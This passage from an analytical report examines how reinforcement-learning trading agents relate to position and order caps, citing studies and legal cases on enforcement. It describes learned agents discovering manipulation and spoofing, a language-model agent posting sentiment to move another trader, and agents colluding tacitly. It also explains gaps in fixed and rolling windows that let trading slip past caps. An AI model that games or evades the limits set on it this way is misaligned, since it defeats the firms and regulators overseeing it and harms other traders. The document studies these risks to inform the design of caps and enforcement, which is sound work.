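Mizuta also trained the same program on fixed prices that its trades could not affect, as in a backtest on historical data, and the program did not learn to push the price. Backtesting is still not a safe way to train a capped agent. In the two-venue example, a backtest without price impact would calculate profit as 300*x*, which grows without limit, so the agent would fill the cap on A and then buy as much on B as its actions allowed. In a live market, where its trades move the price, its profit would fall back to zero at 600 contracts.

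The closest experiment to a capped learner is in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), where an agent had 21 trading steps, could trade at most 15 units at each step, and had to finish with no holdings. The agent observed the time, its inventory and the price. After 500 training runs, it bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last. In 1,000 new simulations with medium volatility, this earned a small but statistically significant profit. A rival method, which had the right model of the market and estimated its parameters from 500 simulated orders, lost money.

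The profit comes from how prices move in this model. Each trade shifts the price permanently by an amount proportional to its size raised to the power 0.1, so a trade twice as large moves the price only 7 percent further. Twenty purchases of one unit raise the price about fifteen times as far as one purchase of twenty units. The agent can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell in a single block. In the Tokyo data, splitting a purchase hardly changed its impact, so real markets should offer much less of this profit.

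The cap on trade size probably never affected the agent. Under the paper's formula, a trader who buys equal amounts for 20 steps and sells at the last step does best by buying about 0.07 units a step and selling about 1.4, far below the cap of 15. The agent earned almost exactly the profit the formula predicts for this strategy. The experiment is good evidence that a learner with very little information can find a profitable way to move the price, but not of how a learner responds when a cap limits its trades.

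Two details weaken the result. Tsaknaki and colleagues based their highest volatility level on Microsoft's shares in April 2018, and at that level neither the agent nor any other method made a statistically significant profit. The agent succeeded only when volatility was less than a fifth as high. The training reward also counts the value of what the agent buys without deducting the purchase price. Reversing the sign of that term made the agent sell first, so its decision to start by buying came from the reward formula.

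### Profit outside the count

In some experiments, the agent trades in one market to profit in another. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, studied a trader with a stake in a benchmark, a published price that many contracts use to determine payments. Suppose the trader holds swaps that gain $10,000 for every cent the benchmark rises. If it loses $5,000 buying shares to raise the benchmark by 3 cents, it ends up $25,000 ahead.

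That early version used hand-written strategies. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies that the manipulator learned by reinforcement learning. The manipulator earned less from its trades but significantly more from its contracts tied to the benchmark. Under natural assumptions, the other traders and the people on the opposite side of those contracts were worse off. A limit on the manipulator's shares alone would not cover the benchmark contracts, which were the reason for the trades.

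A language model gives a capped agent another way to earn more without holding more shares. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) built a learning agent that could hold at most 1,000 shares, long or short. The agent output a number of shares to buy or sell and a sentiment score between −1 and 1. Meta's Llama 3.2 turned the score into a social media post about the stock. A second trader read a simulated feed of such posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone. The learning agent's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio.

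Byrd tested nine securities over five days of real Nasdaq order data, with 180 trials in each setting. The agent's profit averaged about $533 when it could not post and about $803 when it could. With posting, profit rose for seven of the nine securities, and the second trader lost more. The holdings limit was the same in both settings, so the extra profit came from the second trader's trades, which the limit did not count.

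The size of the gain is uncertain. The standard deviation of profit across trials was above $1,000 for eight of the nine securities, and Byrd measured the effect only on the training data. Without the second trader, the agent's profit fell from several hundred dollars to about $20 on new data. Byrd also did not run a version without the 1,000-share limit, so the experiment cannot show whether the limit made the agent rely more on posting. The language model in this study writes posts and does not choose the trades, so the results provide little evidence about traders that use a language model to make decisions.

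### Several learners in one market

Counting each agent separately also misses what agents do together. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, analyses a market maker whose reward is its wealth minus a penalty for holding inventory. Its designer gives it no spoofing action, but it can place ordinary orders, some of them large, to buy or sell at the best prices, and it spoofs when it places them in a certain sequence.

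The profit comes from how other traders react to the order book. Cartea and colleagues measure the book's tilt as (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *a*), where *b* is the number of shares buyers want at the best price and *a* is the number sellers offer. They call the book sell-heavy below −1/3 and buy-heavy above 1/3. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, immediate sell orders for Apple shares arrived about 0.61 times a second when the book was sell-heavy and 0.06 times when it was buy-heavy. The orders were smaller when the book was sell-heavy, but they still sold about five times as many shares per second. A market maker that needs to buy can therefore place a large sell order, wait for the book to tilt and other traders to start selling, and buy from them.

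Cartea and colleagues derived conditions under which spoofing is the best strategy, without training a program. For every stock they examined, the conditions held for some range of the inventory penalty. When they hold, any algorithm that finds the best strategy would spoof, although one that learns imperfectly might not. A limit on completed trades would not count the cancelled orders that make spoofing work. A higher inventory penalty does discourage spoofing, because the large order may trade by accident and leave the market maker with unwanted shares.

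They then added a second learning market maker. When both learned in advance, they either coordinated their spoofing or got in each other's way, depending on their starting inventories. When both learned while trading, they came to coordinate, either by each taking advantage of the other's spoofing or by one doing so while the other allowed it. If one firm owned both programs, checking each program's orders separately would not reveal that they were tilting the book together. In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a 2025 thesis that updates this work, García Arenas relaxed several assumptions, for example by adding a price trend and a fixed end to trading, and manipulation could still arise in every version.

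Learning agents can also coordinate by trading less. Suppose two agents with the same forecast trade in the two-venue market and pay the same average price. If each maximises its own profit, each buys 200 contracts and earns 20,000 cents. If each bought only 150, each would earn 22,500 cents. Either could earn still more by buying more while the other held back, so economists expect such restraint to break down unless something enforces it.

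Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that learning agents can sustain this restraint without any agreement or communication. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the paper under the same title, describes the setting as a generalised version of Kyle's 1985 market, repeated indefinitely. The traders use Q-learning, a simple method of keeping a running estimate of the value of each action in each state.

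Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms. When there is little random trading and many investors who don't respond to information, the agents learn price-trigger strategies. They hold back while the price looks normal, and trade aggressively for a time if it suggests that another agent has stopped holding back. In other conditions, the agents hold back because of a learning bias that the researchers call over-pruning. Aggressive trades sometimes lose money by bad luck, and the agents never try them again. If all the agents make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more than competition would allow.

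The simulated agents earned more than they would have in competition, whether or not their behavior counts as collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that collusion means a secret agreement, so it can't occur without agreement or intent. That is a fair objection to the word, and the distinction may matter in court.

A cap on combined positions addresses agents that together trade too much, so it would never detect this form of coordination. In the example, collusion reduces the combined purchase from 400 contracts to 300. If the two agents belong to one firm, the cap must address the competitive outcome instead. Trained separately, the agents buy 400 contracts and earn 40,000 cents, when buying 300 would have moved the price less and earned the firm 45,000.

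### How far the evidence reaches

None of these experiments caps a learner's trading on one venue, account or instrument and measures how much it trades on the others. A direct test would train the same agent four times, with no cap, a cap on one venue, a cap on each venue and a cap on the sum, and compare the total traded and the price each time. Based on the two-venue example, the first two runs should give the same results. The experiments establish two steps in that prediction: learners can find profitable sequences of trades that nobody designed, and they can increase their profit through something that a fixed cap does not count. They do not test whether a binding cap causes the shift, or how large the shift would be in a realistic market.

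The shift is likely to be smaller than the example predicts, partly because training may fail. In *Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Portfolio Optimisation*, Lu (2023) tested several standard methods in a simulated market with price impact. Three performed poorly because the rewards were too noisy, including the one Tsaknaki and colleagues used and the one Byrd used. This fits the failure of Tsaknaki's agent at high volatility. A real market is noisier than most simulators and changes over time.

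Fees also discourage shifting. Suppose venue B charges 50 cents per contract. After buying 100 contracts on A, the agent buys 150 on B, stopping when the next contract would earn less than the fee. Its total is 250 contracts, down from 300 without the fee. The agent stays off B altogether only if the fee reaches 200 cents. Simulators without fees can exaggerate how much a learner would trade. Jafree and colleagues added a charge of one basis point, a hundredth of a percent, to prevent what they call "costless unrealistic round-trips".

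When the substitute is a different instrument, the agent also faces basis risk, the risk that the two prices move apart. Suppose the reward subtracts *y*²/2 cents for holding *y* contracts of the substitute. The agent then buys 100 of them instead of 200, or about 67 if the penalty is doubled. A large enough fee would stop the agent from buying any, but no penalty of this form would, because the first contract adds almost no risk. Basis risk has no effect on an agent whose reward does not account for risk, and it is close to zero for the same contract on two venues.

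The strongest objection is that many agents have nowhere to shift their trading. Cheridito and Weiss note in their 2026 paper that most learning market makers have had only a simplified set of actions, such as choosing the price of one buy order and one sell order. The market maker that Jafree and colleagues trained could only place and cancel orders at the best prices in one market, so it could not have learned to use another. The learning programs that ESMA describes produce signals, not orders.

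This objection holds only while nobody else at the firm trades on B. Suppose the firm runs one agent on each venue, and every month its managers give more capital to the agent that earned more. If a cap holds back the agent on A, the agent on B will tend to earn more and receive more capital. The firm's trading then moves to B, although neither agent has learned to shift and each has stayed within its own limit.

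## Orders kept below a threshold or spread over time

An agent can get past a cap on a single venue if the cap applies separately to each order or each minute. It can trade the same contract in smaller orders, or make some of the trades a little later.

Suppose a firm sets a limit of 1,000 contracts, and an agent trades in orders of 100. It buys 1,000 contracts at 10:00:59 and another 1,000 at 10:01:00, then sells all 2,000 gradually during the afternoon. Whether it has breached the limit depends on how the limit measures time:

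| What the limit measures | Highest count | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Each order | 100 | No |
| Trades in each clock minute | 1,000 | No |
| Trades in any 60 seconds | 2,000 | Yes |
| Position at the close | 0 | No |
| Position at every moment | 2,000 | Yes |

### Fixed windows

A fixed window is a counter that resets to zero at set times. HKEX's *Orion Central Gateway (OCG)*, a guide to the Hong Kong exchange's order gateway, describes a window that lasts one second and starts on the clock second. If a broker entitled to 8 messages a second sends 12 between 10:23:36 and 10:23:37, the gateway accepts the first 8 and rejects the last 4. But if the broker sends 8 at the very end of one second and 8 at the start of the next, all 16 get through within a few milliseconds.

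A stretch of time no longer than the window can overlap two windows, so it can contain up to twice the cap. Changing when the window starts doesn't prevent this. hftadvisory, a newsletter on trading systems, quotes CME Group's description of its message limit, which says that the interval begins with the first message and the count resets when the interval ends. With a limit of 500 messages a second over three seconds, up to 1,500 messages could still arrive just before a reset and another 1,500 just after it.

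A burst of activity around the time a cap resets hardly matters for a computer that needs protection from sustained overload, because the average rate stays within the cap. It matters more for prices. Under a daily cap of 100,000 shares, an agent can buy 100,000 just before the close and another 100,000 just after the next morning's open.

### Rolling windows and token buckets

A rolling window counts the orders of the last 60 seconds, whatever the clock reads. The pre-trade check keeps a list of recent orders and their total size, *S*. When an order for *q* contracts arrives, with a cap of *L*, the program follows three steps:

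1. Delete every order that is 60 seconds old or older, and subtract its size from *S*.
2. If *S* + *q* is no more than *L*, accept the order, put it on the list and add *q* to *S*.
3. Otherwise, reject the order.

In the example, the list at 10:01:00 still contains the 1,000 contracts from 10:00:59, so the check rejects every further order until 10:01:59. No 60-second stretch can contain more than *L* contracts, because the last order accepted in that stretch passed a check that counted all the others. The list has to include orders still waiting to trade. Otherwise, the agent could leave ten orders for 1,000 contracts each waiting, and all of them might fill in the same second.

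An exact list takes more memory and computation than a counter. Upstash, whose software limits requests to online services, offers an approximation that assumes requests arrived evenly during the previous window. Under a cap of 1,000 contracts a minute, an agent that bought 1,000 at 10:00:59 would appear, at 10:01:30, to have bought only 500 in the last minute. It could then buy 500 more, for a total of 1,500 in 31 seconds. A trading firm should use the exact list if it has the memory and computing power.

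A token bucket needs only two settings, a capacity *C* and a refill rate *r*. An order for *q* contracts uses up *q* tokens, and the check rejects the order if the bucket has too few. MQL5, a website for developers of trading programs, gives a formula that updates the bucket each time an order arrives:

tokens = min(*C*, tokens + *r* × seconds since the last update)

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses this method for its message limits and calls the two settings the burst size and the refresh rate.

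A token bucket with capacity *C* and refill rate *r* lets through at most *C* + *rT* over any *T* seconds. With a capacity of 1,000 contracts and a refill rate of 1,000 a minute, an agent can still trade 2,000 in a minute, half of them at once and the rest as the tokens return. To guarantee no more than 1,000 in any minute, the capacity and the refill per minute must add up to 1,000, such as 400 and 600. The MQL5 article makes a similar mistake. It suggests a refill rate of two orders a second as a safety margin under a broker limit of three, but its example bucket has a capacity of five, so five orders could go out at once.

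Neither method limits how much an agent accumulates. In the earlier example, a cap of 100,000 shares a day kept the average price impact to 0.2 percent. An agent can buy 100,000 shares on each of ten days without breaching that cap and end up with a million. If the square-root law holds over ten days as it does within one, the average impact grows to about 0.63 percent, √10 times the intended ceiling. Most of the evidence concerns orders completed within a day, so the multiple is uncertain. A firm can narrow the gap by applying caps over several rolling windows at once, covering a minute, a day and a month, but only a position limit caps the agent's total holdings.

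### Positions that vanish by the close

A position limit applies to everything the trader has accumulated, but its effect depends on when someone measures the position. Exchanges and the CFTC rely on daily reports from large traders, which give positions at the close. A trader with a limit of 1,000 contracts could hold 5,000 at noon and sell 4,000 in the afternoon, and the report would show 1,000. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained bought at 20 steps and sold everything at the last step, so a check at the close would always have shown a position of zero.

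Position limits apply throughout the day, not only when positions are reported. The CFTC (2010) reaffirmed this in an advisory, adding that a trader who exceeds a limit at any time breaks the law even if the position is back within the limit by the close. CME Group's *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025) applies the same rule to the exchange's own limits. A trade counts toward the limit from the moment of execution, even if its price depends on a settlement price that the exchange publishes later. A breach is a strict liability offence, so the exchange need not prove intent, but it considers the breach's size, length and profitability when deciding what action to take.

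Checking positions only at the close can miss breaches that happen during the day. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2018), accounts run by the principals of Ziemba Capital Management exceeded a limit of 950 lean hog contracts in December 2017. The firm was over the limit at the close on December 7 and added to its position the next morning, bringing the excess to 287 contracts. It exceeded the limit again during the day on December 11, by 120.9 contracts, and on December 12, by 25.3. The fractions arise because the exchange converts options into an equivalent number of futures. A check at the close alone would probably have missed the last two breaches. The firm lost money closing out the excess and paid a $40,000 fine without admitting or denying the violation.

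Strict liability also applies to people who have no plan to move a market. FX News Group's *CME Group fines retail trader for alleged position limit violations* reports that an individual held 332.7 feeder cattle contracts at the close on January 28, 2026, which was 10.9 percent over the limit. A trader can even breach a limit without trading, because some limits fall as a contract approaches expiry. CME Group's limit for live cattle falls from 600 contracts to 300 and then to 200, so someone who keeps holding 500 goes over when the limit drops to 300.

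Unfilled orders do not count towards CME Group's position limits. A trader with 900 contracts and a limit of 1,000 can have open orders for 500 more and breach the limit only when they fill. A firm's own pre-trade check should include those orders, as Cboe's does. Regulators can also set a separate limit on intraday positions, as India's did for index options in 2025.

### Short positions just below the disclosure level

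The best measurements of how thresholds affect trading come from disclosure rules. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Under an EU rule that took effect in November 2012, short sellers had to notify the regulator when their net short position in a company reached 0.2 percent of its shares, and publish it under their names at 0.5 percent. Each further 0.1 percentage points required an update. Positions above 0.5 percent were legal, but competitors could see them.

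Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2016), in *Flying Under the Radar*, used both the published and the confidential notifications for German shares, from November 2012 to March 2015. They separated positions at their highest level so far from positions that had once been higher. An investor just below 0.5 percent in the first group had never published that position, while one in the second group already had. If investors were avoiding publication, only the first group should hesitate there, and that is what they found:

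| Short position, at its highest so far | Chance that the next change is an increase | Average time at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.39 percent | 42.3 percent | 21.3 trading days |
| 0.40 to 0.49 percent | 33.8 percent | 26.0 trading days |
| 0.50 to 0.59 percent | 51.4 percent | 16.7 trading days |

In the second group, nothing unusual happened just below the threshold. The hesitation also remained when Jank and colleagues compared different investors' positions in the same share on the same day, and one investor's positions in different shares on the same day. This is strong evidence that some investors avoid the threshold, though far from all do, since about a third of the time the next change still took the position past 0.5 percent.

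These investors stayed below the threshold by trading less. The EU rule adds an investor's shares and derivatives together, so replacing a short position with options would not have kept it off the public record. A cluster of positions just under a threshold therefore isn't evidence of evasion. When a rule counts many kinds of position, a cluster can mean that the threshold is restraining traders, and a supervisor has to check whether the same traders are trading in ways the rule doesn't count. The EU rule, for example, measures positions at midnight, so it leaves out a short position opened and closed within the day.

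The restraint left other investors facing prices that were too high, because someone with bad news about the company had stopped selling. In a 2019 version of the paper, Jank and colleagues estimated that when the threshold was potentially holding a short seller back, the share went on to lose 1.0 to 1.4 percent a month after adjusting for risk. In the published version of 2021, they attributed the secrecy to a general policy of protecting profitable strategies from competitors.

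### Trades of fewer than 100 shares

Small trades on American exchanges are a more ambiguous case. Until December 9, 2013, the consolidated tape, the public record of US share trades, left out almost all odd lots, which are trades of fewer than 100 shares. *What's Not There* (O'Hara, Yao and Ye, 2011) examined Nasdaq's own records for 120 stocks and found that odd lots grew from about 14 percent of trades in January 2008 to at least 20 percent at the end of 2009. They were 19 percent of trades in the median stock and 66 percent in one stock.

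Odd lots made up only about 4 percent of shares traded by the end of 2009 but accounted for 30 percent of price discovery, the process by which new information enters the price. Trades of exactly 100 shares accounted for about another 50 percent. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that informed traders were probably splitting their orders, perhaps because odd lots did not appear on the tape. The abstract of the published version, also titled *What's not there*, gives the odd-lot share of price discovery as 35 percent and describes it as consistent with traders "using odd lots to avoid detection".

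If avoiding the tape had been a main reason for trading in odd lots, their use should have fallen once the tape included them. The SEC staff analysis *Odd Lot Rates in a Post-Transparency World* (2014) found no visible decline for company shares in the first three weeks. For exchange-traded funds, the odd-lot rate dipped two days after the change and recovered by the end of the month. Odd lots in the cheapest shares had dropped sharply on October 25, more than six weeks before the change, and the staff could not rule out that traders were anticipating the new rule.

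Later data are consistent with the staff's main finding. Odd lots rose from 18 percent of trades in December 2013 to 22 percent in September 2014, according to *Odd Lots Revisited*, by the brokerage firm Instinet. In *Odd-lot trading in U.S. equities*, Roseman, Van Ness and Van Ness (2018) found a small increase after reporting began, which they consider inconsistent with the idea that traders were splitting orders to stay off the tape. By August 2025 the share had reached 66 percent, according to *Retail Trading Insights*, by the exchange operator MEMX. MEMX notes that higher share prices lead to more odd-lot trading and that professional algorithms often trade in odd lots.

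Some odd lots don't come from small orders. In an example from the SEC staff, someone buys 1 share from a seller offering 100, which leaves 99. The next buyer wants 100 shares, and gets 99 from that seller and 1 from another. The tape then shows three odd lots, although only one person placed an order for fewer than 100 shares. The change in reporting was the natural test of the theory that hiding drove the growth of odd lots, and the results did not support the theory. Some traders may still have used odd lots to hide, since overall rates cannot show what each trader did.

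### Remedies and their costs

Lowering the threshold is the simplest response, but a weak one on its own. Jank and colleagues repeated their test of share returns with invented thresholds above and below the real one and found no effect, which suggests that investors respond to the threshold set in the rule. They would probably cluster below a new one too.

Lower size thresholds can also make large trades more expensive. On November 3, 2025, the SEC reduced the round lot, the standard unit for quotes, from 100 shares to 40 for shares priced between about $250 and $1,000. *Smaller round lots* (Castaneda-Dawkins 2026), a New York Stock Exchange study, compared 232 affected securities with 104 slightly cheaper ones whose round lot stayed at 100. The median gap between the best buying and selling prices narrowed by 25 percent for the affected securities, which helped small traders, and widened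 by 21 percent for the others. But the amount available at the best prices fell by 34 percent for the affected securities, and the cost of filling a $100,000 order rose by 35 percent, compared with a 3 percent fall for the others. Because the SEC changed a quoting rule rather than a trading limit, these results are only a rough guide to what a lower cap would cost.

Rolling totals close the gap where one window ends and the next begins without affecting most traders, but they restrict those with a legitimate reason to trade in bursts, such as a company hedging after sudden news. A company that used its whole allowance at Monday's close could trade again on Tuesday morning under a fixed daily cap, but would have to wait until Tuesday's close under a rolling 24-hour cap.

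A graduated limit charges an agent more for each contract past a threshold instead of stopping it there. In the two-venue example, where an uncapped agent buys 300 contracts, suppose the firm charges the agent 1 cent for the 101st contract, 2 cents for the 102nd and so on. The agent stops at 200, because the next contract would cost more than it earns. It no longer has a reason to stop exactly at 100, but it buys twice as much as a hard cap would allow. The total also depends on whether the firm counts contracts across both venues. If each venue has its own schedule, with the first 100 contracts free, the agent buys about 133 on each, or 267 in total.

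CME Group's accountability levels are already a graduated system. A trader may exceed them without breaking a rule, but the exchange may then ask about the position and the strategy behind it, and can order the trader to stop adding to the position or to reduce it. This flexibility brings ordinary traders paperwork and uncertainty, since they cannot know in advance whether the exchange will object. CME has also used message surcharges. Under a policy described in FX News Group's *CME Group to expand Globex Excessive Messaging Threshold*, a firm may face a $10,000 surcharge if it sends more than 10 million messages in a day and exceeds a ratio of 500 to 1 between messages and volume.

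Randomised review makes it harder to time trades around a check. Suppose an agent is over its limit for a quarter of each day. A check at the close may never catch it, but four checks at random times each day will catch it on a given day with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent. Over five days the probability is 99.7 percent. A 68 percent chance of a $10,000 penalty will not stop an agent trained to maximise average profit if the extra trading earns more than $6,800. Random reviews also take up the time of honest traders who must answer questions about positions that turn out to be fine.

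### Laws against deliberate splitting

The model for a law against splitting is the American rule on cash. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add together transactions they know one person made in a single business day. Because this window is fixed, someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday triggers no report. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code covers the gap by making it a crime to structure transactions, or split them up, to evade the report, even if the money didn't come from crime.

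Purpose is hard to prove. In 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who had used bank cheques for less than $10,000 each to pay a casino debt, because the prosecution had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, so the government now has to prove only that the person meant to evade the report. That also made the law easier to enforce against innocent people. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 at a time because the shop's insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash. The Internal Revenue Service seized money that small businesses had earned legally, and in 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money from an illegal source or money structured to conceal another crime.

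A similar law for trading would cover ways of splitting orders that a fixed count would miss. It would also burden the many investors who split orders to get better prices, since they might have to document their reasons. US futures rules already contain a purpose test. According to CME Group, CFTC staff have suspended a requirement to combine accounts that follow substantially identical strategies, except where someone uses such accounts to "willfully circumvent" position limits. A firm that copies one trained agent into ten accounts has ten nearly identical strategies, perhaps without anyone intending to get around a limit.

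Investigators can look for a person's purpose in emails, instructions and testimony. For a trained agent, they have the reward formula, the training records and the orders, which may not be enough to establish purpose. Suppose the reward subtracts a penalty each time the pre-trade check rejects an order. Training will then favour orders just under the cap, but training an agent to comply with the cap would do the same.

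Daily totals are more informative than order sizes. A firm can train the agent once with a cap of 10,000 shares per order and once with a cap of 5,000, then compare how much it trades in a day. If the total stays the same while the number of orders doubles, the agent is getting round the cap, whether or not anyone intended it to. If the firm uses the agent anyway, someone has made that decision knowing what the agent does, and investigators can examine it. A law that depends on purpose may therefore give firms a reason not to run the test. Strict liability for the total gives them a reason to run it, because they would be responsible for a breach whether or not they had tested the agent.

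## Accounts under common control

Strict liability for a combined total works only if someone knows which accounts to include. Under the legal test of common control, several accounts count as one trader if the same person or firm directs them. Courts in China and the United States have ruled on traders who placed orders through other people's accounts.

### The Yishidun case

Yishidun International Trading, also known as Eastern Dragon, traded Chinese share-index futures by computer. According to the Chinese courts' summary of the case, it concealed from the exchange that it controlled 26 accounts besides its own, 19 in the names of individuals and 7 in the names of companies. Caixin's *High-Frequency Trader Found Guilty of Manipulating Futures Market* (2017) reports that the firm's general manager, Gao Yan, and a futures broker, Jin Wenxian, had borrowed or bought these accounts.

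Between June 1 and July 6, 2015, as the Chinese stock market began to crash, the firm traded 3.77 million index-futures contracts and made 389 million yuan. It earned about 103 yuan per contract, on contracts worth more than a million yuan each. A firm that earns so little per contract needs enormous volume, and an exchange can more easily overlook that volume when it appears to come from 27 separate customers.

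In June 2017 a Shanghai court convicted Yishidun of manipulating the futures market, in China's first criminal verdict on high-frequency trading. It fined the firm 300 million yuan and confiscated the 389 million. Gao and Liang Zezhong, the head of business development, received suspended prison sentences. Jin, also convicted of embezzling from his employer, got five years.

Besides using the hidden accounts, the firm had connected its own trading system directly to the exchange in early 2015, the NZ Herald reports, so its orders skipped the broker's systems and arrived sooner. In *人工智能时代滥用技术优势交易行为的刑法规制*, an article on AI trading and criminal law, the law professor 刘 (2026) adds that nobody had tested the system, and that its speed won the firm most of the trades at the best price and left other traders with the next-best price.

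The two problems need different fixes. If the exchange had added the accounts together, it would have seen the firm's full volume, but the firm would still have been faster than everyone else. Sending every order through the broker's checks would have removed the speed advantage, but the orders from all 27 accounts could still have passed if the broker checked each account separately.

Yishidun replied that the verdict did not suggest its strategy had distorted the market, and that its system "merely gave it a speed advantage over other traders". It said an independent audit had found no manipulation as people understand the term outside China, and that the fine was at the lowest end of the range. Press reports of this reply include no answer about the hidden accounts. The firm has a point about the legal basis, because Chinese law at the time did not list this conduct as a form of manipulation.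 The court relied instead on a catch-all clause covering "other methods". According to 刘, it weighed the hidden accounts together with the untested system, the help from a broker and the firm's dominance of the best prices. The case therefore leaves open whether hiding the accounts would have been a crime by itself.

In August and September 2015 the exchange responded to the crash by cutting the cap on index-futures trading to 10 contracts a day per investor and raising the deposit on non-hedging trades from 10 to 40 percent. By June 2016 trading in futures on the CSI 300, the main index, had fallen 99.5 percent from a year earlier. The cap was severe for an honest trader with one account, but someone with 27 undisclosed accounts could still buy 270 contracts a day.

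### The Hunt family's soybeans

In the American case, two brothers, Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, entered the soybean futures market in mid-1976. The limit was 3 million bushels per person. These facts come from *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1979), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

By January 1977 each brother held 3 million bushels for March delivery, and their purchases had matched almost exactly in date and size. Over the next six weeks each made eight more transactions, on the same days and through the same broker. An employee of the family's energy company prepared statements of their combined holdings and profits.

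With both brothers at the limit, Nelson Bunker Hunt ordered 750,000 bushels in his son's name on February 25, and on March 3 he ordered another 750,000, split equally among three daughters. The children had not opened the accounts or placed the orders, and they did not have the money, so their father transferred it to them without interest. William Herbert Hunt's son Douglas also began buying, for himself and through a family company, partly with money from his father.

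By April 14 the family held more than 23 million bushels. The regulator's complaint named eight holders: the brothers, five of their children and one company. With a separate limit of 3 million bushels each, the eight could have held 24 million in total, so the family had nearly reached the most that separate counting would allow.

The court upheld the finding that the Hunts had broken the law. The statute requires positions to be added together when one person directly or indirectly controls another's trading, or when people act under an express or implied agreement. The regulator did not have to prove that the Hunts meant to move prices or exceed the limit.

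The Hunts also argued that the limit was arbitrary, because large speculative positions had no proven connection with price changes. The court decided only that the agency had considered the relevant evidence when it set the limit in 1971, and did not rule on whether the connection existed. The Tokyo research on price impact is much better evidence than either side had, although it concerns shares bought within a day, whereas the Hunts held soybeans for months.

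The shared payments and joint profit statement were stronger evidence against the family than the matching purchase dates. Two people who read the same forecast might buy on the same days, but they would not normally pay for each other's purchases or receive a joint statement of profits. This difference matters for learning agents because copies of one program will make matching trades even when nobody has coordinated them.

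### The American test, step by step

Section 150.4 of the CFTC's regulations now contains the test. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), the rulemaking that gave the section its present form, keeps the two grounds from the Hunt case and an existing test based on ownership, and adds a requirement for identical strategies. To find a trader's total, the regulator goes through these questions:

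1. Trading control: which accounts does the trader direct, by power of attorney or in any other way? All of them count, whoever owns the money.
2. Ownership: in which accounts or companies does the trader have an interest of 10 percent or more? Their positions count too, even if the trader has no say in the trading.
3. Agreement: with whom is the trader acting under an express or implied agreement or understanding? Those people's positions count.
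4. Identical strategies: does the trader hold or control positions in several accounts or funds whose trading strategies are substantially identical? If so, the trader must add them up, even where an exemption would otherwise apply.

Take a speculator in corn, where the limit outside the spot month is 57,800 contracts:

| Position | Contracts | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| The speculator's own account | 30,000 | 30,000 |
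| A relative's account that the speculator directs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A company in which the speculator owns 10 percent | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| A company in which the speculator owns 9 percent and has no influence | 20,000 | 0 |
| A friend who has agreed to buy alongside | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 85,000 | 65,000 |

The speculator's own account is at barely half the limit, and the total is 7,200 contracts over it.

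The 10 percent line dates from a 1979 policy statement. The CFTC reasons that a smaller stake in an account someone else directs is unlikely to bring control or to help anyone build a large position through many accounts. Investment firms have long objected that a passive stake of 15 or 30 percent brings no control either. The CFTC has refused a general exemption for passive owners but has added narrower ones over the years. A fixed line is crude, but the CFTC and investment firms can apply it in advance without an investigation.

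One exemption covers companies that a trader partly or wholly owns. The owner may leave out the company's positions if the two really do trade apart, which the rule breaks down into five conditions:

- Neither has knowledge of the other's trading decisions.
- They use separately developed and independent trading systems.
- They enforce written procedures that keep the knowledge apart, including physical separation of the traders.
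- They share no employees who control trading.
- No risk management system passes one side's trades or strategy to the people who control trading on the other.

In the corn example, if the 10 percent company met these conditions, the speculator's total would fall to 45,000, which is within the limit.

The exemption for independent account controllers covers funds, banks and similar institutions that hand their customers' money to outside traders. The institution need not add those customers' positions to its own if the outside trader decides independently, without daily direction from the institution, and does not know what the institution's other outside traders are doing. The trader's total across all its customers must still stay within the limit. The exemption does not apply in the spot month for physically settled contracts.

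### What remains of the identical-strategy rule

The identical-strategy question covers cases that the other three miss. Suppose an investor owns 8 percent of each of fifteen funds, and every fund holds 50,000 corn contracts under the same strategy. Each stake is below the 10 percent threshold, and the investor doesn't direct any fund's trading. But the investor's share of each fund's position is 4,000 contracts, for a total of 60,000, which is over the limit.

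The CFTC's staff has used no-action letters, in which it promises not to refer a type of conduct for enforcement, to narrow this rule in practice almost since it took effect in February 2017. *CFTC's Division of Market Oversight Extends No-Action Relief from Position Aggregation Requirements* (Foley, Licht and Kennedy, 2019) describes that year's letter, which counts positions under identical strategies together only if someone holds them in several accounts to try to get round the limits. The letter also let traders use the exemptions without filing a notice first, as long as they could file one within five business days if asked.

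CFTC staff renewed the relief in 2022 and again in 2025, after a request from FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG (2025). The three industry associations argued that the relief made the exemptions commercially practical and left the CFTC able to monitor the market, and noted that exchanges grant similar relief from their own rules. Ropes & Gray's *CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) gives the current standard as "willful circumvention". The firm adds that, under certain conditions, institutions may now use the account-controller exemption even when the controller is not registered with the CFTC.

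The relief was still in place in 2026, when the CFTC asked to renew its authority to collect position-limit paperwork. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a summary of the CFTC's notice, reports that the agency called the filings under the aggregation rule hypothetical because of the 2025 no-action letter, number 25-21. The rule has not changed. A no-action letter binds the staff who issued it, and the Commission could let this one lapse or write its narrower standard into the regulation.

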